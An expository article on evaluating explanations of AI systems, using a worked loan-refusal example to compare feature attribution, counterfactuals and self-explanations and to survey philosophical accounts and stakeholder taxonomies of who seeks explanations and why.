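# Evaluating explanations of AI systems: who gives them, who seeks them, and for what purpose

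## How is an AI system explained, and how is an explanation judged?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field concerned with making an AI system's outputs or workings understandable to people. The need for such explanations predates the term. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could show which of its rules had led to a diagnosis, because people had written those rules by hand. Most AI systems today learn from data instead. Training may produce a neural network with millions or billions of internal values. Such a system is called a black box because even a person who can read every value cannot say in ordinary terms why it turned down one applicant and accepted another.

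Not every AI system needs to be explained. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) listed postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance among the systems that work without explanations, either because a bad result does little harm or because people trust the system after long study and real use. They argued that other systems need explanations because of incompleteness, meaning that the goal set for the machine leaves out something people care about. For example, a lender can count how often its model predicts defaults correctly, but it can't test for every kind of unfairness because it can't list them all in advance. An explanation gives a person a chance to notice what the goal left out.

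A local explanation covers one output, such as a refused loan, while a global explanation covers how the system behaves overall. Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has given its output. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) find it ironic that the remedy for one complicated layer of technology is another. Because a separate method produces it, a post-hoc explanation can also be wrong about the model. Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does.

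### One refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this formula (all the figures are invented):

Score = 50 + income in thousands of euros − 0.8 × debt ratio in per cent − 10 × missed payments

The debt ratio is the share of income that goes to repaying debts. The bank approves any applicant who scores 40 or more. One applicant earns 28,000 euros, has a debt ratio of 45% and has missed 2 payments. The score is 50 + 28 − 36 − 20 = 22, so the bank refuses the loan.

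One way to explain the refusal is to state how much each input contributed to the output, which is called feature attribution. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), working at the US bank Wells Fargo, describe a version for lenders in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. The lender picks a reference applicant whom it would approve, then divides the difference between the two applicants' scores among the inputs. If the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, each input's share is its weight times the difference between the two applicants' values for that input.

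| | Refused applicant | Typical approved applicant | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 28 | 40 | +1 | −12 |
| Debt ratio (%) | 45 | 30 | −0.8 | −12 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| Score | 22 | 66 | | −44 |

The division gets harder when inputs interact. Suppose the formula also took 6 points from anyone with both a debt ratio above 40% and a missed payment. Those 6 points belong to neither input alone. The usual answer is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It is computed by starting from the reference applicant, swapping in the refused applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each swap changes the score, and averaging each input's changes over every possible order. The 6-point loss occurs when the second of the two inputs is swapped in. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so each is assigned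 3 points. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) builds the widely used SHAP method on this rule and proves that no other additive attribution satisfies three conditions together: the contributions add up to the model's output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model comes to rely on it more.

That proof establishes how to divide a difference, but not which difference to divide. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every additive attribution needs a reference point, and the loan example shows how much the explanation can depend on it. If the same applicant is compared with a different successful one, who has an income of 55,000 euros, a debt ratio of 40% and one missed payment, the contributions become −27 for income, −4 for debt and −10 for missed payments. Income is now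 the main reason and missed payments have dropped to second place, although neither the applicant nor the formula has changed. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) tries two ways of picking reference applicants from those who just pass, and notes that the Shapley rule dictates neither. The bank therefore has to choose the reference as a matter of policy.

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the output, so it needs no reference applicant. The refused applicant is 18 points short, and each percentage point of debt ratio lowers the score by 0.8. The bank would therefore have approved the loan if the debt ratio had been 18 ÷ 0.8 = 22.5 percentage points lower, at 22.5%. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people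 subject to automated decisions, partly because a lender can give them without disclosing how its model works. The explanations were meant to help people understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

There is usually more than one counterfactual. An income of 46,000 euros would also have brought the score to 40, and a record without missed payments would have brought it to 42, though the applicant can't change past payments. The standard method is to report the smallest change that would reverse the decision, but the formula doesn't establish whether 22.5 points of debt ratio is a smaller change than 18,000 euros of income. The income figure is also too high because it assumes the debt ratio stays at 45%. With the same repayments, a higher income would lower the ratio, so about 37,200 euros would have been enough. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving several varied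 counterfactuals and accounting for inputs that change together.

The best global explanation of a simple model is its own formula because, as Lundberg and Lee observe, it represents the model perfectly and people can follow it. A bank that uses a neural network can offer only a simplified description of the whole model, and then has to show that the description is faithful.

All three explanations are true of the same refusal, yet the attribution ranks missed payments first and the counterfactual omits them. Which is more useful depends on the reader. From the attribution, the applicant learns what counted against them, but not what would have been enough for approval. The loan officer learns where to look first. If the missed payments turn out to be a clerical error, the score rises to 42 and the loan is approved. A developer can use the attribution to check that the software applied the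 weights correctly, but an auditor learns about only one case.

The counterfactual gives the applicant a target, gives the officer something to discuss with the customer and shows the developer where the boundary between approval and refusal lies near this case. It is weak evidence for an auditor, because the bank decides which counterfactual to reveal. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that cites income, job tenure and loan size but does not disclose that a different gender would also have reversed the refusal. The formula is far more useful to an auditor, who can run it on thousands of past applications and compare approval rates between groups. Developers and loan officers can read every weight from it, but many applicants would learn little from it without help. None of the three explanations shows whether missed payments predict default. Martens and colleagues distinguish why the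 system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy, and these explanations address only the first question.

### Explanations by example and in free text

Some explanations show cases instead of quantities. *EUCA*, a 2021 framework for end-users, illustrates one type, the similar example, with a house for sale. The system shows nearby houses of similar size and age, whose predicted prices may or may not match that of the house for sale. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) adds prototypes, which are cases that represent a whole class, and influential instances, which are the training cases that influenced the model most. The refused applicant might see a past customer with an income of 29,000 euros, a debt ratio of 44% and two missed payments, whom the bank also refused. People understand such comparisons quickly, but showing real customers' files creates a privacy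 problem for the bank.

A language model can also write an explanation in ordinary sentences, either of its own answer or of figures from another method. It might write that the bank refused the loan because of high debts and missed payments, which matches the formula. It might instead cite unstable employment, which sounds just as sensible, but the formula doesn't use it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation seems. They doubt that plausible self-explanations are faithful, mainly because a model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, with no access to a record of how it reached that answer.

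The experiments are kinder to self-explanations than this argument would suggest. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from health, business and ethics. Other models had to predict how the tested model would answer the second case of a pair, once with its explanation of the first answer and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

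Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, the gain is 6 of the 30 possible points, or 20%. The tested models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations also scored higher than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is evidence against the view that a model has no special knowledge of itself. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, for example, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the genders were reversed.

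Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten older open-weight models to edit a text just enough to flip their own verdict on it, then checked whether the verdict flipped. The rate of successful flips rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among proprietary models, so the benefit of size may fade once models are reasonably capable. When Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues told the models to name the key evidence before editing, the explanations looked better, because the edits were smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked as important, but they were less faithful, because the edits flipped the verdict less often.

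### Three levels of evaluation

No human reader helped score the flips or the gain, which affects what such results can support. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels in 2017, and researchers still use their scheme.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing their real task. For example, loan officers would decide actual applications with and without the explanation, and the experimenter would count the errors they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted such experiments to include explanations written by people as a baseline. This type of evaluation gives the most direct evidence, but it is also the most expensive because it takes experts' time.

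Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people, but with a simpler task. Volunteers might choose the better of two explanations, predict the system's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change to get a different output. For example, a volunteer who has read that approval needed a debt ratio of 22.5% should be able to predict that 30% would still have meant a refusal (the score would be 34). A volunteer who gets this right has understood something about the system, though perhaps not what a loan officer needs to know.

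Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a computed measure as a proxy for quality, such as the number of inputs an explanation mentions or the share of edits that flip a verdict. Mayne and colleagues' test also belongs in this category, because it copies the prediction task but has language models make the predictions. It therefore shows that the information is in the text, but not whether an applicant could extract it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought computed measures were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them, but also accepted them for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

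Most researchers in the field used computed measures without first testing explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that 128, or 0.7%, tested explanations with people. That figure is probably too low, because they searched for human testing only in titles and abstracts and so missed studies that reported it only in the body of the paper. An earlier review they cite put the share at one in five among 300 papers from leading conferences, which is still a small minority. Some of the tests were also weak, because researchers only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, yes or no, or recruited students to stand in for doctors and pilots.

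### Giver, seeker, purpose and use case

An evaluation with real users must establish who those users are and what they are trying to do. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) treats an explanation as dependent on its use, its audience and what the system producing it can know. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) ask who needs the explanation, what needs explaining and how to deliver it. The explainer gets less attention. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests only in a footnote that the relation between the giver and the receiver of an explanation also matters.

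The context of an explanation has four elements. The explanation giver is the person, organisation or system that supplies the explanation. This term is distinct from "provider", which in EU law means whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The explanation seeker is the person or body that wants the explanation or has a right to it. The purpose is what the seeker wants to do with the explanation. The use case is the setting, meaning the task, the stakes, the time available and the rules that apply.

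In the loan example, the bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. It is also the giver, so it chooses the typical applicant with whom the attribution compares everyone else. The seeker may be the loan officer, an end-user who works with the score, or the applicant, an affected person who may never see the score. The use case is consumer credit, where the stakes are high. The applicant can spend an evening reading the letter, while the officer may have only a few minutes per file. An applicant whose purpose is to reapply next year needs the debt-ratio target, but that target is of little use to an applicant who wants to contest the refusal and needs to know which two payments the bank believes they missed.

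## Why does a good explanation depend on who asks and why?

The refused loan had three true explanations, each suited to a different reader. Philosophers of science argued over the same difficulty long before the term XAI existed. Most treated explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact, which left out the listener. Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, considered this the original mistake and added a third term, the context in which someone asks. He argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the same words can express several different questions.

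### The three parts of a why-question

A why-question has a topic, which is the fact that puzzles the asker; a contrast class, which is that fact together with the alternatives the asker has in mind; and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he didn't eat a pear instead, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. Or they may want to know why he didn't refuse, and the answer has to give a motive. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want to know what moves it, which is the heart, or what purpose it serves, which is to bring oxygen to the tissues.

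Someone who answers "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A" makes four claims: the topic P is true, the alternatives in X are false, A is true, and A is a reason of the requested kind. If the question assumes something false, that assumption needs to be corrected. For example, an applicant who asks why the bank refused their application while it is still under review needs to be told that the bank hasn't refused it.

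The same refusal under the same formula can need different explanations. The refused applicant, with a debt ratio of 45% and two missed payments, scored 22 and needed 40. Suppose a colleague with the same income and debts but no missed payments got a loan, with a score of 50 + 28 − 36 = 42. If the applicant means "why me and not my colleague?", the answer is the missed payments. The debts are irrelevant because the colleague has them too. Now suppose the bank approved the applicant last year, when the debt ratio was 20% and everything else was the same, for a score of 50 + 28 − 16 − 20 = 42. If the applicant means "why this year and not last year?", the answer is the higher debt ratio. The missed payments are irrelevant because they also counted against the applicant last year.

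Feature attribution has the same structure, because the reference applicant serves as the contrast. Van Fraassen's theory suggests choosing the reference applicant to match the seeker's question, rather than letting the bank decide. This is difficult in practice because people often don't state the contrast, as *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) points out, so the bank would have to ask or guess.

The relevance relation matters just as much. A person who asks "why?" may want a cause, a justification, a purpose, a motive or a function. "Your score was 22" gives the applicant a cause, but it does not help one who wants the bank to justify counting missed payments at all. *Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) proposes a design procedure in which the user first specifies the kind of reason wanted, and the designer then builds a method that supplies it or shows that no method can.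 A chemist, for example, might ask which part of a molecule led a neural network to its classification.

Van Fraassen also proposed grading an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. In one of his examples, a university admitted a lower share of women than of men, although each department admitted both at about the same rate, because women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. "Janet is a woman" seems to explain why the university rejected Janet, but it adds nothing once we know that she applied to history. Anyone who suspects a lender of bias would have to make the same kind of check. Van Fraassen had less confidence in this part of his theory and offered no formula for weighing the criteria.

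### Explaining as an act, with understanding as its aim

A correct answer doesn't always help the asker understand. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) summarises a theory from a 1983 book by the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in which explaining means acting with the intention of producing new understanding in someone by correctly answering a question. The answer doesn't have to cite causes, and whether it succeeds depends on the person's interests and background knowledge. Sovrano and Vitali infer that filling in the blanks of a template isn't explaining. By that standard, a refusal letter assembled from stock reasons isn't an explanation, even if every reason is true.

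Achinstein's view is hard for software to meet because the software would need a model of human intention. Sovrano and Vitali instead had a program answer the general questions a person probably has but hasn't asked (why, what for, how, when). They added such answers to an IBM credit approval system and tested it on more than 100 people, who did better with the added answers than with the original static explanation (p = 0.036). This is modest support from one system, but it suggests that a program can achieve some of what Achinstein wanted without having intentions.

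Andrés Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argued that the field should work out what understanding is before building methods to produce it. Philosophers have traditionally required an explanation to be true. Páez thinks nobody can meet this requirement for a single decision of a black box, because even a person who knows every weight in the network can't trace the decision to particular causes. But people can understand something through a representation that is partly false. A subway map distorts distances and the position of tunnels, but passengers can rely on it because the lines, stations and intersections are right. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, although the theory is strictly speaking false. Páez wants simplified models of AI systems to be "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher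 Catherine Elgin. The models should be as faithful as possible, and it should be clear where they break down.

According to Páez, people show that they understand something when they can say what would happen if things were different. Someone who has heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming knows why the earth is warming, but doesn't understand why if they can't say how a huge volcanic eruption would affect temperatures.

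Páez's case against true explanations does not hold for some kinds of explanation. A counterfactual can be exactly true of a black box, because a lender can run its model again with a debt ratio of 22.5% and see whether it approves the loan. Páez replies that trying out inputs gives only weak generalisations about the model's behaviour and no understanding of how it works. That understanding matters a great deal to a developer, who needs to know whether the model will still work on new kinds of applicants, but an applicant who wants to reapply does not need it.

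### From philosophy to a definition

Participants at a seminar in Germany in January 2019 found that they were using "explainability" in different senses. A working group set out to write a definition that software engineers could use in a specification. The seminar's report, *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), records the group's conclusion that explainability is "not an absolute requirement but relative", meaning that a system is explainable only in certain respects and to certain groups.

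Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, developed the group's definition. A representation of some information explains a matter to a target group if and only if processing it makes any representative member of that group understand the matter. Their example is a navigation system that sends a driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because of an accident. The log of traffic messages contains the reason and would satisfy an engineer, but the average driver needs the same information as a symbol on the map, so only the symbol is an explanation for the driver.

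Other researchers then revised the wording, and Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compared and merged the main versions in *In Terms of Explainability*. The table shows their definition beside three earlier ones, from a 2019 paper by Köhl and colleagues, Chazette's 2023 dissertation, and a 2024 chapter by Schwammberger and colleagues.

| Definition | Who has to understand | What the information must do | What else the definition mentions |
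|---|---|---|---|
| Köhl and colleagues | Any representative of a target group | Make them understand | An aspect of the matter; a context |
| Chazette | The addressee | Contribute to understanding | A context |
| Schwammberger and colleagues | A target group | Make the matter understandable | A goal |
| Leue and colleagues | A representative of a target group | Contribute to understanding | A context; a goal |

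In the loan example, the information is the content of the bank's letter, and the matter is the refusal, though it could also be the whole scoring system. The target group is refused applicants. A representative has the knowledge and abilities typical of that group, so the letter can still count as an explanation even if one applicant can't understand a percentage. This is convenient for engineers, but it serves individuals less well than Achinstein's account, because that applicant still lacks an explanation they can understand. The context includes the time available and the people and systems involved. The goal might be to help the applicant decide whether to reapply. Leue and colleagues require only that the information contribute to understanding, because explaining often takes several exchanges.

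Their definition of an explainable system goes further than the earlier ones by separating the system that explains from the system that needs explaining. The explaining system, in its own context, must have some means of producing an explanation of a matter in the other system, in that system's context, for a target group and with a goal. In their example, a man orders from a smart coffee machine, gets nothing after several attempts and gives up. Later, an app on his phone tells him that the machine was being cleaned. The app thus explains the machine's behaviour at a different time and in a different place. If one system fills both roles, it is self-explainable. Bohlender and Köhl had already allowed the explanation to come from another system, a human expert or an ordinary printed manual.

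Most credit explanations fit this wider pattern, because a separate program computes the attribution and a member of staff may pass it on weeks later. Errors can enter at either step. Leue and colleagues end by defining an explanation more strictly, as provably correct information that measurably contributes to understanding. They argue for this definition with the example of an imagined ambulance driver who asks a traffic system how to cross a junction safely, and for whom a clear but wrong answer would be worse than none.

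Leue and colleagues' stricter definition requires that one can deduce an explanation from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, but they concede that models of the surroundings are never completely correct. For a neural network trained on past loans, requiring provable correctness would rule out nearly every explanation now available. They support their definition by comparing it with others and applying it to two invented scenarios, but they did not test it on users. Making correctness part of the definition also makes "a wrong explanation" a contradiction in terms, although much of an evaluator's work is finding wrong explanations. It seems better to treat correctness as a requirement for a good explanation than as part of what "explanation" means.

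### Would a persuasive falsehood pass?

Some such requirement is needed to answer the main objection to the whole approach, which is that if a good explanation is whatever satisfies its audience, a convincing lie is a good explanation. In *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, Kim (2018) asks why we shouldn't offer oncologists something hypnotic if the only aim is to make more of them trust an AI's predictions. The worry is practical, since experiments have found that even empty explanations can please people.

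Philosophers who define explanation without reference to an audience avoid this problem. Carl Hempel, whose 1948 paper with Paul Oppenheim set the terms of the modern debate, required both the explanation and the fact it explains to be true, and treated understanding as a matter for psychology. He likened explanation to mathematical proof, which is valid whether or not anyone follows it (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024, *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*). Kim illustrates the position with a small boy who asks why his brother has Down's syndrome and receives a research paper on chromosome 21. On this view, the paper is a correct explanation even though the boy doesn't understand it.

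The reason a model refused a loan is the same for every reader, so an auditor can check the bank's letter against the model without knowing who will open it. But the bank needs more than accuracy to choose which facts to put in the letter. A printout of every calculation in a neural network would be true and complete but useless to the applicant.

Van Fraassen's theory rules out outright lies, because giving an answer includes claiming that its reason is true, but its relevance relation leaves a gap. He allowed that an asker might count even witches' spells as relevant, and relied on the later grading of answers to reject them. An applicant who believes in astrology could ask for an astrological reason, and the true position of Saturn would then be a relevant answer. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued that if van Fraassen sets no limits on relevance, anything can explain anything. If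 he does set limits, they said, he has to admit that good theories have some objective merit besides fitting the observations, which he wanted to deny. Páez, though sympathetic to the role of the audience, also thinks that the theories of van Fraassen and Achinstein lack any objectivity.

One reply is to limit relevance to actual causes. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, do this in a formal model of conversation. In their example Bob asks Alice why she is tanned, and she answers that she was in Rome. She could have got the tan from a sunny trip to Rome or from some other cause, such as a tanning salon. Three facts are in play (Rome, sun in Rome, salon), and five combinations of them would leave her tanned:

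| Rome | Sun in Rome | Salon | Is "because I was in Rome" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |

Bob rules out the three combinations in which Rome was not a cause, so he learns that it was sunny there, although Alice never mentioned the weather. If he had already known about Rome and the sun, only the top two rows would have been possible, and the answer would have ruled out neither, so it would have been true but useless to him. The listener therefore affects how useful an explanation is, but not whether it is true.

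The restriction also excludes remarks that only make an outcome less surprising. "The bank refuses many people from your district" might satisfy an applicant, but it doesn't explain the refusal if the formula doesn't use the district.

However, an explanation that cites only true causes can still mislead through its choice of causes, as with the lender that kept quiet about gender. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) give a similar case in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*. A woman who earns 50,000 euros is told, truthfully, that she would have got the loan if she earned 100,000, but she isn't told that a man with her salary would have got it.

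Kim addresses the problem of deception by testing the audience. An explanation passes the grasp-ability test to the extent that its recipients can correctly answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different, provided that the explanation is reasonably accurate and they didn't get the answers right by luck. In Kim's example, a Black applicant accuses a bank of discrimination after an AI system rejects their mortgage application. The bank submits ten equally qualified fake applications, five from white applicants and five from Black applicants. The system accepts all five white applicants but only two of the Black applicants. The bank finds that the system has linked African American names to poor districts, and tells the applicant. The explanation is good only if the applicant can now say that a whiter-sounding name would have raised the chance of approval.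 Someone guessing between the two possible answers would be right half the time, but would get five such questions all right only once in 32 attempts on average.

The test usefully measures what people can do instead of how satisfied they feel, and Kim suggests that regulators could set minimum scores for each field. Its weakness is that the scores depend on which questions count as "relevant". If the bank writes the questions and asks only about income, applicants can score full marks and learn nothing about race.

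Asher and colleagues close part of that gap by setting conditions on what an explanation must contain. They start with what puzzled the person who asked. An applicant who didn't expect to be refused had incomplete or mistaken beliefs. If she thought only income mattered, an adequate explanation must include a counterfactual that changes something else, such as her debts. If she was wrong about a fact the system used, the explanation must include a counterfactual that corrects it. To be fair as well as adequate, it must also reveal every prejudicial factor that affected her, so the bank in their example would have to disclose that a man with her salary would have succeeded. All the counterfactuals must stay fairly close to her actual case, because an applicant who differed too much from her would be a different person.

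This reply is the most complete and the hardest to carry out. Somebody has to decide which factors are prejudicial, and no list of them will be complete. The bank may also be unwilling to cooperate, so Asher and colleagues model the exchange as a game in which the applicant questions a bank whose interests may differ from hers.

### True enough, and fit for the purpose

Together, the replies define a reasonable explanation as one that is true enough about the system and lets the seeker do what they wanted it for, whether or not it pleases the audience. This rules out the hypnotic explanation, which isn't true enough, and the complete printout, which the seeker can't use. The woman's true but selective counterfactual also fails if she wanted to know whether the bank had treated her fairly.

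The purpose of an explanation also determines how accurate it must be. The refused applicant needed a debt ratio of 22.5%. If the bank rounds this to "about a fifth" and the applicant gets down to 20%, the new score is 42 and the loan is approved. If the bank rounds it to "about a quarter" and the applicant gets down to 25%, the new score is 38 and the loan is refused again, even though the rounding error is also 2.5 percentage points. Either figure would do for an applicant who only wanted to know whether debt had counted against them, while a developer checking the software needs the exact one. Whether an explanation is accurate enough for its purpose still depends on how the model behaves.

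The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published an official version of this standard in 2021. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, asks for the following:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
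- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle requires only that an explanation exist, so a worthless one can satisfy it. The principles of meaningfulness and explanation accuracy correspond roughly to the two parts of "reasonable", although people may understand an explanation without being able to use it. NIST accepts that these two principles can conflict, since a detailed account may be accurate but too hard for its audience to follow. It also separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, so a bank can explain correctly how its model reached a bad prediction. The principles set no thresholds for meaningfulness or explanation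 accuracy.

The knowledge-limits principle covers whether the system should have given an output at all, which the philosophical accounts leave out. If a bank built its scoring model on data from salaried borrowers, the model may have no sound basis for scoring a freelancer with irregular earnings. In that case, the bank shouldn't use the score, even if the explanation of it is accurate and readable.

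## Who seeks explanations of AI systems, and what does each want to know?

In the loan example, the applicant, the loan officer, the developer and an auditor might each want an explanation of the refusal. With a real bank, the list would also include its managers, a regulator, lawyers and the past borrowers whose records were used to train the model. Since 2018, researchers and standards bodies have tried to sort these people into a manageable number of groups.

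### Sorting seekers by role

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, defined six roles by how a person relates to an AI system. Creators build or own the system, operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors use those outputs to make decisions. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose personal data trained the system, and examiners audit or investigate it. Someone who plans a drive with a phone app is operator, executor and decision-subject at once. In a bank, these roles belong to different people. Tomsett and colleagues count customer-facing staff as operators, and the senior employees who decided how the bank should act on each score as executors.

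Creators want to know what to improve, operators whether they have entered the right data, and executors whether the output is a sound basis for a decision. A decision-subject may want to challenge the decision, get a different one next time, or satisfy their curiosity. A data-subject may want to know what would happen if the company deleted their data. A system that compares each new case with stored cases would change at once, but a neural network would stay the same until someone retrained it. An examiner looking into an old decision needs the explanation the system would have given at the time. A bank that has since retrained its model can't supply this unless it kept the old model or stored the explanation.

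These interests can clash. The refused applicant wants to know how to get a better score, while the bank may fear that applicants who know this will game the system. Listing the roles helps a bank notice such conflicts early and decide what each group may see. But the roles can be hard to assign. Tomsett and colleagues debated among themselves whether the executor of a medical recommendation is the doctor, who acts on the system's advice and is responsible for the treatment, or the patient, who makes the final choice.

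The same five researchers also sorted people by motive, into four communities, in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018). Developers want to test and debug their applications. Theorists want to understand how neural networks work in general. Ethicists, who include lawyers, journalists and policy-makers as well as computer scientists, want assurance that systems are fair and that someone is accountable for them. Users want to decide whether to act on an output, or to justify having done so. This classification separates people with the same training who want different things, such as a computer scientist who studies networks and one who campaigns against biased ones. It is too coarse to distinguish the people involved in a single decision, because an insurer's front-line staff, its director and its clients all count as users. Preece and colleagues also observed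 that users, unlike the other three communities, write little of the research on explainability. This may be one reason so much of it serves developers.

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard from the IEEE, an engineering association, that covers five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Developers are not included because they apply the standard. For each group, the draft defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5. A robot reaches level 1 for users if it comes with a manual, level 3 if it can answer "why did you just do that?" and level 4 if it can answer "what would you do if...?". For accident investigators, level 1 requires a recording of the scene around the robot, level 2 a time-stamped log of inputs, commands and outputs, and level 4 a log of the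 reasons for its main decisions. A system can reach different levels for different groups. For example, an imaginary robot teddy bear in the article reaches level 2 for investigators but only level 1 for the public, which it meets by announcing that it is a robot.

This design lets an assessor answer yes or no at each level. But the assessor checks only whether a feature is present, so a robot could pass even if few users follow its answers to "why" questions. The published version, IEEE 7001-2021, keeps the same five groups, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. None of them fits the refused applicant, although the draft covers loan recommendation systems. The nearest is the general public, whose first two levels concern whether the system identifies itself as a machine and what data it collects. An applicant could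 learn both and still not know why the bank refused the loan.

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) treats affected people as a separate class, alongside users, developers, deployers and regulators. It also lists 29 "desiderata", its term for people's interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands, and links each one to the classes most likely to hold it. For example, developers want to find bugs, users want to trust the system as much as it deserves, affected people want fairness, deployers want staff to accept the system, and regulators want to know who is accountable for mistakes. The paper links users to 14 of the desiderata but affected people to only four (fairness, ethics, informed consent and security), and none of the 29 is the wish to contest a decision.

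Langer and colleagues drew the list from more than 100 publications, most of which claimed, without testing, that explanations would help. Of the 34 sources on fairness, 31 included no test. Of the eleven sources that tested whether explanations affect trust, two reported an effect, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. Where a publication didn't specify who wanted something, Langer and colleagues mostly used common sense to decide which class to list it under. The list is therefore weak evidence of what people want, though it is a good record of researchers' views on the question.

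One of their distinctions is still useful for evaluation. An applicant may want the bank's system to be fair, and may also want to be able to tell whether it is. An explanation can help the applicant tell, but it can't by itself make the system fair. An experimenter can therefore test the explanation by counting how many applicants notice an unfair rule. The number of unfair refusals also depends on what the bank does after someone notices.

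The table places seven people from the loan example in the four schemes.

| Person | Preece and colleagues | Tomsett and colleagues | IEEE 7001 | Langer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who built the model | Developer | Creator | None (applies the standard) | Developer |
| Loan officer | User | Operator | User | User |
| Manager who adopted the model and set the rules | User | Executor | None (applies the standard) | Deployer |
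| Refused applicant | User | Decision-subject | General public, at best | Affected party |
| Past borrower whose data trained the model | Unclear | Data-subject | General public | Unclear |
| Financial regulator | Ethicist | Examiner | Safety certifier | Regulator |
| Lawyer contesting the refusal | Ethicist | Examiner | Lawyer or expert witness | Regulator |

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on methods for meeting stakeholders' explainability objectives (ISO/IEC, 2025). It includes guidance on which methods suit which objectives over the life of a system. Its scope names academia, industry, policy makers and end users as stakeholders. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention affected people.

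### What a person knows and what they want to do

Schemes that group people who seek explanations usually infer what they need from their group. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that a role mixes what people know with what they want to do. Developers usually know a lot about machine learning and want to fix their models, so researchers tend to assume that case-by-case debugging tools are for experts. But an auditor may want the same detail without the same training. A doctor and a patient may both count as "consumers" of a medical model, yet they need different explanations. Suresh and colleagues also reject the common alternative, a scale from novice to expert, because it ignores what people learn from living with a problem.

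They describe knowledge and needs separately instead. Knowledge can be formal (from study), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from someone's own life and values). Each type can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the surrounding society. For a loan, the grid might look like this:

| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training a model | Experience with standard modelling software | Tricks picked up on the job |
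| Lending | Theories of credit risk | Experience with a bank's loan files | Having been in debt |
| Society | The history of discrimination in lending | Familiarity with everyday AI products | Values, and memories of dealing with banks |

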